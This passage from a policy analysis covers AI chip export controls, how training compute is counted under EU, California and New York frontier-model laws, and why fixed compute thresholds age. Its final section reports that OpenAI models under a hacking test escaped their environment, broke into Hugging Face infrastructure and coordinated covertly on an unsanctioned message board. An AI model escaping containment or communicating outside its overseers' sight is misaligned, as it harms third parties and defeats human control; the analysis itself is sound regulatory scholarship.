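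This fairly exact rule soon became uncertain for political reasons, because it had amended parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar complained that it was now unclear whether foundries had to do the checks at all. The decision also raised doubts about an older requirement that exporters get a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS took until May 31, 2026, more than a year, to confirm that this requirement still applied (Wise, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*). Firms could not tell from the text of either rule what BIS would enforce.

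BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, kept the foundry presumption but removed some of the ways to avoid it for designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence. Morrison Foerster note that the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### Refusing lawful business

Nobody seems to have measured how much lawful business the knowledge duties cause chip exporters, distributors or universities to turn away. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and their causes differ.

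In May 2019, days after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within about a week, after the Commerce Department clarified that this was allowed. Vagueness caused this overcompliance, since it ended as soon as IEEE got an answer. Similarly, in October 2022, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories the new rules covered.

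The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped accepting new work with Huawei in April 2019, a month before the Entity List decision, citing federal investigations of the company. An unclear rule did not prompt this decision, so a clearer one would probably not have changed it. Fear of investigation affects individual researchers too. In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for them. That result mostly reflects the Justice Department's prosecutions of academics under its China Initiative, so it is weak evidence about export rules.

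In October 2024 BIS issued guidance for financial institutions. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* lists "customer and transaction derisking" among the guidance's four core compliance steps, and Davis Polk read the guidance as giving banks an affirmative duty to investigate possible violations. A bank that drops an exporter it finds hard to check is therefore following official advice, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. The study by Borchert and colleagues shows that losing a bank can do an exporter considerable harm.

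High penalties can lead firms to refuse lawful sales even when the law is clear. In June 2026 BIS announced a penalty of about $36 million against Bosch, the German engineering company, for sending $72 million of sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. The sensors have uses in phones and cars. After a case like this, another supplier might reasonably stop selling Huawei anything, even products that need no licence.

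The model of overcompliance suggests that the effect should vary with profit margins. Suppose that an exporter has a doubtful order and no other buyer for the goods, and that the fine would be twice the value of the sale, the maximum that BIS imposed on the toolmaker Applied Materials in February 2026. The exporter should expect to lose money on the sale if the chance of a fine is more than half its profit margin. A distributor with a 10 per cent margin should therefore refuse once it thinks the chance of a fine is above 5 per cent, while a chip designer with a 70 per cent margin should refuse only above 35 per cent.

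If so, the same penalty makes distributors very cautious but deters the designer much less, even though the designer probably knows more about where its products go. A chip shortage reduces the difference, because a designer with other customers waiting loses little by refusing one. Individuals also risk prison, which no profit margin offsets.

### What enforcement catches

The three penalties that BIS has announced against Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch show how slowly this kind of law works.

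| Company | Value of the exports | Penalty paid to BIS | Violations | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $45 million | $95 million | 2015 to 2021 | July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2021 to 2022 | February 2026 |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 2020 to 2024 | June 2026 |

Cadence's penalty came more than four years after its last violation, which is longer than an AI chip stays at the leading edge. Bosch's came within two years, partly because the company reported itself. In all three cases, BIS had already named the buyers on its Entity List of restricted customers. It is harder to prove that a company ignored warning signs about an unlisted buyer.

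The Justice Department prosecutes the more deliberate cases. On December 8, 2025, it announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump announced that the H200 could be exported to China.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip cost $30,000, the Houston case involved about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the middle estimate.

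The best-known case now is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting on it. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company and three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence, because it was Singaporean on paper. US officials are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

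In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He had learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 it put the company on a "no-sell" list. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

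*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had followed the rules. His written claim is more careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes Nvidia never supplied such chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting" them to China or was going to. The legal test is broader, because a seller that was aware of a high probability of diversion, or that avoided finding out, would legally have had knowledge even if nobody there believed it. Whether Nvidia was in that position is for investigators to determine, and public information does not settle the question.

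If the reporting is right, the exact rule missed Megaspeed because it depended on where the company and its parent were based. The vague duty could have caught it, since BIS lists a buyer with little business background as an example of a red flag, but it did not stop the sales for about a year and a half. McGuire calls the episode a massive compliance failure and a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang also concedes in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone.

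Vague duties can reach cases that exact limits miss, but only if somebody has the time and incentive to look for them. The companies have the information but profit from the sale, and BIS has had few staff in key regions. In 2025 it had one export-control officer to cover Southeast Asia. An agency regulating frontier AI might review only a handful of developers, but chips pass through many resellers and data centres, and a buyer can change its name or owner faster than officials can investigate it. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with the technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such oversight would need far more investigators than BIS has had.

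BIS has mostly responded by replacing judgement with exact rules. The foundry presumption was one example. In September 2025 the agency extended the Entity List to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, while smaller stakes remained a red flag. That November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. Exporters can now check the destination, where previously they had to judge the customer's behaviour. Many harmless buyers in those countries will have to wait for licences, and BIS will need staff to read the applications.

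The January 2026 conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese recipient to run "rigorous" checks on who uses the chips remotely. American officials will have difficulty verifying those checks.

### Discretion and certainty

The government's best argument for discretion is speed. Chipmakers can design a new chip just below a published limit and sell it within months, while a letter to a chipmaker takes effect at once. The August 2022 letter covered the H100 before Chinese customers could buy it in quantity, which a rule with a long comment period might not have done. A letter can also restrict one product whose danger isn't captured by the formula, such as the H20 with its fast memory, without restricting every other chip that has fast memory.

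The threat of a letter may not keep companies well clear of the limits, as officials might hope it would. Nvidia launched the H20 despite the commerce secretary's public warning about redesigned chips. It may have judged that the threat was unlikely to be carried out, and for about a year it wasn't.

Industry argues that companies can plan around a strict rule but not around a government letter. Nvidia built the H20 to a published limit and then lost $4.5 billion on it, and reading the regulations more carefully would not have prevented the loss. Foreign customers who cannot count on American chips also have a reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia's loss supports this argument less than it seems to, because the company chose to work at the edge of a limit after a cabinet secretary's public warning. The argument is stronger for smaller suppliers, which get no such warnings and cannot absorb a loss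 of that kind.

How well discretion works seems to depend on what follows the letter. The 2022 and 2024 letters led within about two months to general rules that every company could read. The H20 letter instead led to a negotiation, and the government changed its position within three months.

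## What counts as training compute

Frontier model laws publish their compute thresholds, which should spare firms the kind of surprise Nvidia had with the H20. But a developer still has to decide which of the computing it did over a year or more counts as training, and then estimate the total.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

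Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds, and the H100's peak 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations per second, so the total is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the Californian one of 10^26.

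The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 50 per cent, which would give 5.1 × 10^25. A developer that left utilisation out would get 1.03 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that it had passed California's threshold. Numerical precision also matters, because the Commission counts all operations equally. With 8-bit numbers, on which the H100 is twice as fast, the same chips running for the same time at the same utilisation would count as 7.2 × 10^25. The TPP measure in the export rules adjusts for precision.

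The other method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token (one multiplication and one addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours, which matches this estimate if the chips ran at about 35 per cent of their peak speed.

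The methods usually agree less closely. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product.

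The Commission instead lets a developer choose any method, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. Suppose the true total is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and the design formula gives 8.6 × 10^24 while the hardware formula gives 1.2 × 10^25. Both estimates are within 30 per cent of the true total, but only the higher one makes the developer subject to the law. A developer that had made both calculations might struggle to call the lower one its best judgement, but it is not required to make both.

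### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The AI Act's preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what cumulative compute includes. Pre-training is the long first run on a huge amount of data, synthetic data are training material generated by a model, and fine-tuning is shorter training after pre-training. The Commission considered an exhaustive list impossible because methods change so quickly, so it adopted a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

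It then explained how the rule applies to common cases. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count failed experiments whose results it threw away, safety tests, or research that helped only by teaching its staff something. It can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score a main model's answers. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data are publicly accessible, because a developer may not be able to tell them from other public text.

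A developer must estimate a model's training compute before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total, even after release, because the Commission treats everything the same company later does to the model as part of its lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations that receives another 5 × 10^23 every month would exceed the threshold in the third month.

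The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Here it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so "training compute" has two meanings in the same document. The lower threshold is only an indication, since a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

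### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take a model that someone else trained and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission uses a compute threshold here too, and treats a modification that took more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations.

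For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model is well below it. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model above the systemic-risk threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company would then be a provider, and it would have to notify the Commission and manage systemic risk. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for customers that modify its model.

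The one-third criterion also leaves a gap. Suppose a company starts with an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification is less than a third of the original. On a literal reading, the company is not a provider and nobody has to notify the Commission. The criterion is only indicative, though, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so it could still intervene.

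A bigger weakness is that small amounts of training can change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with only about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. This was one test, and the researchers used specially prepared data, so the model may not have improved much at anything else. But someone who wants to make a model better at one dangerous task needs only that kind of narrow improvement. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it called primarily forward-looking.

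### California's counting clause and a borderline case

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones.) The law does not specify a method of estimation or a margin of error, and it does not mention synthetic data.

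Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data.

| Item | Operations | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Unclear |
| Total | | 1.15 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.15 × 10^26 |

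The developer is covered in California only if the compute used to generate the synthetic data counts. A lawyer could argue that it does, because "shall include" suggests that the list is not exhaustive, and because the law covers models "trained using" a certain quantity of computing power. The opposing argument is that generating synthetic data is neither a training run nor a modification of a model, and that California's legislators could have mentioned synthetic data by name, as the EU's preamble had since 2024. No court or agency seems to have settled the question.

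In the EU, this model would be far above the 10^25 threshold whether or not the compute used to generate its synthetic data counted. At a tenth of the size, the total would be 1.15 × 10^25, and the synthetic data would decide whether the threshold applied. The guidelines clearly count that compute, but apparently not if the developer publishes the data, in which case the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24. Few companies would want to give competitors their training data to avoid some paperwork, though a company that already planned to publish might welcome the exemption.

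Erben and colleagues propose a different test, under which computing counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. In the borderline case, synthetic data from a separate, finished model would not count, because they could be used to train any model, but data that the model generated for itself during training would. They also suggest that developers could usually leave out items that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, reasoning that thresholds differ by factors of ten. The synthetic data here fall below that limit, at 17 per cent of the total. A 20 per cent error makes no legal difference for a model at 4 × 10^26, but it determines whether this model is over the threshold.

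Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about how much of the process to count. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and updating the model on it took about 10^11. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computing. Erben and colleagues would count all of it. SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably covers all of it too.

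The definitions also leave some uncertainty about whether the law covers companies that fine-tune other people's models. Because the clause includes the original run, a slightly modified copy of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold when training the model, and a small company that only fine-tuned it has not. The natural reading therefore seems to be that the law does not cover that company. New York's law has the same definitions, however, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether that law covers them.

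### Distilled and merged models

In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which keeps much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, producing the student's training examples took 2 × 10^24, and training the student took 5 × 10^24. The European total for the student is 7 × 10^24, because the Commission leaves out the compute used to train a parent model, in this case the teacher. The California total is either 5 × 10^24 or 7 × 10^24, depending on whether the examples count as synthetic data. The student is below both thresholds, although the teacher its abilities come from is above both.

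Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, that a company could train a large teacher and sell only the student in the EU. He added that the strategy might fail because the AI Act has other ways to classify a model as high-impact. The Commission has since said it considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product. It is unclear whether producing a student is such a process. In California the company would still be a frontier developer, since SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student.

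It is unclear whether a developer's own student model escapes the European threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a law firm's blog, reads the guidelines as attributing the original model's compute to distilled versions. This reading has some support, because the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If the student is legally the same model as the teacher, it is already above the threshold, but if it is a new model, the annex on counting excludes the teacher's training. The Commission does not say in the guidelines which passage should prevail.

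The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, tried to deal with distillation directly. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim's assumed price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, and at 35 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The student in the example would have cost about $7 million, so the law would have covered it.

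The provision was narrower than it looks, because its duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The provision would mainly have reached the smaller, cheaper versions that large companies make of their own best models. It was also fairly vague, because it covered only distilled models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to those of the original model and did not define how similar they had to be.

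When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, which were made by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. That bill repeats California's counting clause word for word and drops the distillation provision. Since Hochul signed it in March 2026, a distilled model is a frontier model in New York only if its own total exceeds 10^26, a test that is easier to apply but misses more models. If the student is below that threshold, a developer that trained the teacher is still covered, but it does not have to publish a risk summary when it releases the student or report safety incidents that involve only the student.

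Other amendments broadened the law. They removed the $100 million minimum cost from the original definition. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $144 million, but if the rental price had fallen below about $1.25 an hour, such a run would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside that definition. The amendments also added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the count, which, as Cooley notes, can push a model over the threshold after pre-training has finished.

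The amended act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write regulations, a power that Cooley says California's agencies lack. The office could perhaps settle whether synthetic data count. It would have more difficulty restoring distilled models to the definition, because the legislature deliberately removed them. A draft federal bill also follows California's definition, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The article adds other ways to derive a model from a larger one with little compute, such as pruning, which removes parameters, and quantization, which stores them in fewer bits.

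Merging models can raise the compute count sharply. Combining the parameters of several models into one takes very little computing, but the Commission adds together the compute that went into all of them. Merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each would produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, although it might be only slightly better than any of the three. Erben and colleagues warn that this could discourage a useful technique, since some developers routinely merge parallel branches of the same training run. The guidelines also do not explain how to count two merged models that share an ancestor, though the sensible approach is to count the shared training once.

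Developers can also combine models without merging them. Harned describes a system in which six openly available language models read and improve on each other's answers. Together they beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on a test of how well models follow instructions. Building the system required no new training, so there was no training compute to add. Systems like this use more compute to answer each question, but none of these laws count that compute.

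### Who can check the figure

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on the figures developers reported and had no independent technical way to verify them.

The EU has the strongest powers. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the developer reached it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold doesn't send the Commission an estimate to check.

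California's SB 53 requires a transparency report that includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but does not require developers to disclose its training compute. New York's disclosure statement must list a company's owners, addresses and contacts, although the state office can ask for more. In both states, a developer that decides it is below 10^26 does not have to explain why, and the authorities might learn of a mistake only from an investigation or an employee. California protects employees who report violations, but New York removed such protections when it amended its original act.

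Companies voluntarily publish little about how they train their models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods. Even their estimate of the compute used to fine-tune Llama 3, which Meta documented unusually well, relied on a guess for one of the numbers.

Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement that Willison, a programmer, quoted on his blog. At the prices used above, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would put the model above the European threshold, but the calculation assumes a rental price and a utilisation that Anthropic did not give, and it is unclear what the company included in the cost.

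If an outside estimate of 10^26 is off by up to a factor of three, as Epoch AI's figures can be, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. That is good enough to identify a model several times over the threshold, but not to distinguish 9.5 × 10^25 from 1.15 × 10^26.

A regulator with access to a developer's records could do better. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating large differences between the hardware-based and design-based estimates, and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The second check would catch some false reports, but it would also flag honest developers of distilled models, which are designed to perform well for their compute.

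The hardware could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms, and the most practical uses cloud companies' billing records, which supply most of the inputs to the hardware formula. These records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and one cloud company's records do not show what a customer rented from another.

Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power meters alone are less reliable because other computing jobs can use as much power as AI training. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, which is easy to notice, but a large weather simulation could draw the same amount.

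The most direct evidence would come from a meter on the chip. The H100 has counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, regulators could start relying on them between 2032 and 2034.

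Even a perfect meter would only count operations. It could not show whether they were used for training the model, safety testing, generating synthetic data or a failed experiment, and the EU guidelines treat these uses differently. For the borderline developer in California, the meter might confirm that the chips had performed 1.15 × 10^26 operations. The state would still need records of what each job was for, and someone would have to decide whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

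## How fixed compute numbers go out of date and how laws change them

Even if a developer and a regulator agree on how to count a model's training compute, the threshold they compare it with could be out of date. The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European threshold of 10^25 both date from 2023, and training has changed a great deal since. Developers spend more on training, so more models exceed a fixed threshold, which tends to make the law over-inclusive. They also get more capability from each operation, so models below the threshold can do things that once took far more compute, which tends to make the law under-inclusive. If a legislature raises the threshold to account for larger budgets, the law will miss more of these capable models.

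### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Other developers follow, so each year more of them pass a threshold that only the leaders had reached. In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and projected about ten by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. These are 90 per cent intervals, and they are wide because the forecast depends on how much companies invest and how they divide their chips among models.

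Cheaper chips have a similar effect. If computing per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, roughly the recent trend, a run of 10^26 operations that first cost $144 million would cost about $85 million after two years and $50 million after four. A law aimed at a few rich companies would start to reach others. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, calls this "scope creep".

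Scope creep is less serious than the forecasts suggest, because the forecasts count models but the heaviest duties fall on companies, and one large developer might account for ten of the models above 10^26 operations. In California, a smaller company that passes the threshold has to publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework.

The forecasts may also be too high. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more improvement for the money. A developer's newest and best model can therefore exceed the threshold by less than its predecessor did, or fall below it.

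### The same ability for less compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) provides the usual estimate of progress in training methods. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, matching the performance of a model that needed 10^26 operations when a law passed would take about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. At the ends of the range, the two-year figure would be about 3.6 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25.

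The estimate is based on how well models predict text, not on how dangerous they are. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to find a software vulnerability or plan a biological attack falls at the same rate. The estimate also covers data only up to 2023 and mostly leaves out gains from training after the main run, so it may understate more recent progress.

Computing power used after training, when the model answers questions, can also improve its results. In September 2024 OpenAI published results for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems when it gave one answer to each. With the same training compute, it solved 93 per cent when OpenAI had it produce 1,000 answers to each problem and used a scoring program to pick the best. A user with enough money can therefore get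 somewhat better results from a model below the threshold.

Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that lawmakers could also count the compute used to run a model. This would be difficult because a developer cannot know before training how much compute its customers will use, so it could no longer work out its legal position in advance.

The best recent evidence that capable models can fall below the American threshold is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations. If so, most of them are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained anything larger, but the framework, the transparency reports and the compulsory incident reports only concern models above 10^26. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on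 its models anyway, but another company in the same position could lawfully publish nothing.

McCandlish's "most" could be true even if Anthropic's strongest models were well above 10^26, because the company also sells small, cheap models. But the statement does show that the threshold in the law no longer covers the ordinary products of one of the leading developers.

### Should the number go up or down?

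Suppose that when a law passed, the largest training run used 10^26 operations, and lawmakers worried about the abilities of models trained with at least that much compute. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then a year later the largest run would use 4.5 × 10^26 operations, while about 3.5 × 10^25 would be enough to produce the abilities that worried lawmakers.

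| Years since the law passed | Compute of the largest run | Compute needed for the original ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After two years, a regulator who wants to keep watching the largest models should raise the threshold from 10^26 to about 2 × 10^27. One who wants to keep covering every model with the original ability should lower it to about 1.25 × 10^25, 160 times less than the raised threshold. No update can do both, so people who agree that 10^26 is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

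Transformer argues for raising the threshold over time. New dangers should appear first in the models that use the most compute, so regulators could test those models and raise the threshold whenever they found nothing alarming. Only a few of the richest companies would ever have to comply. The argument for lowering the threshold is that a model able to help with a biological attack does not become safer when larger models are built. Transformer's article mentions this question but leaves it open.

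By its own logic, though, the threshold should rise only if the tests find no dangerous capabilities, and that condition no longer seems to hold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained access to outside databases. This is a reason not to raise the threshold yet, but it doesn't justify a much lower one, because regulators would then have to watch many more models, most of which would be harmless.

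### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason could be either the law's compute threshold or its definition of an incident.

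The definition was enough by itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the bill that September, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
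- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in, which rules out two of the four. The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers autonomous cyberattacks only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm at Hugging Face was far below that scale.

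Deception comes closest to fitting the episode. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated it in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A lawyer could call that subverting the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit. The case would then depend on the vague test of whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The state evidently thought their behaviour did not.

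The compute threshold might also have excluded the break-in. The law requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages them to report those involving smaller models. OpenAI does not normally publish training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the escaped models exceeded 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the incident reportable unless the legislature had also changed the definition.

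An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered it. In the version described in a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, loss of control also counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", which presumably includes the cost of repairing a hacked system. Large developers also had to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of compute. Between July and September, the legislature limited the reporting duty to models above 10^26 and removed property damage from the loss-of-control category. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead.

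In Europe, OpenAI did disclose the break-in to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The European threshold is ten times lower, so doubt about the models' compute matters less. The categories are also wider, since the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, without a billion-dollar minimum. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

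But the Act's definition still depends on harm, so the duty to report would have been much less clear if the models had escaped without damaging anything.

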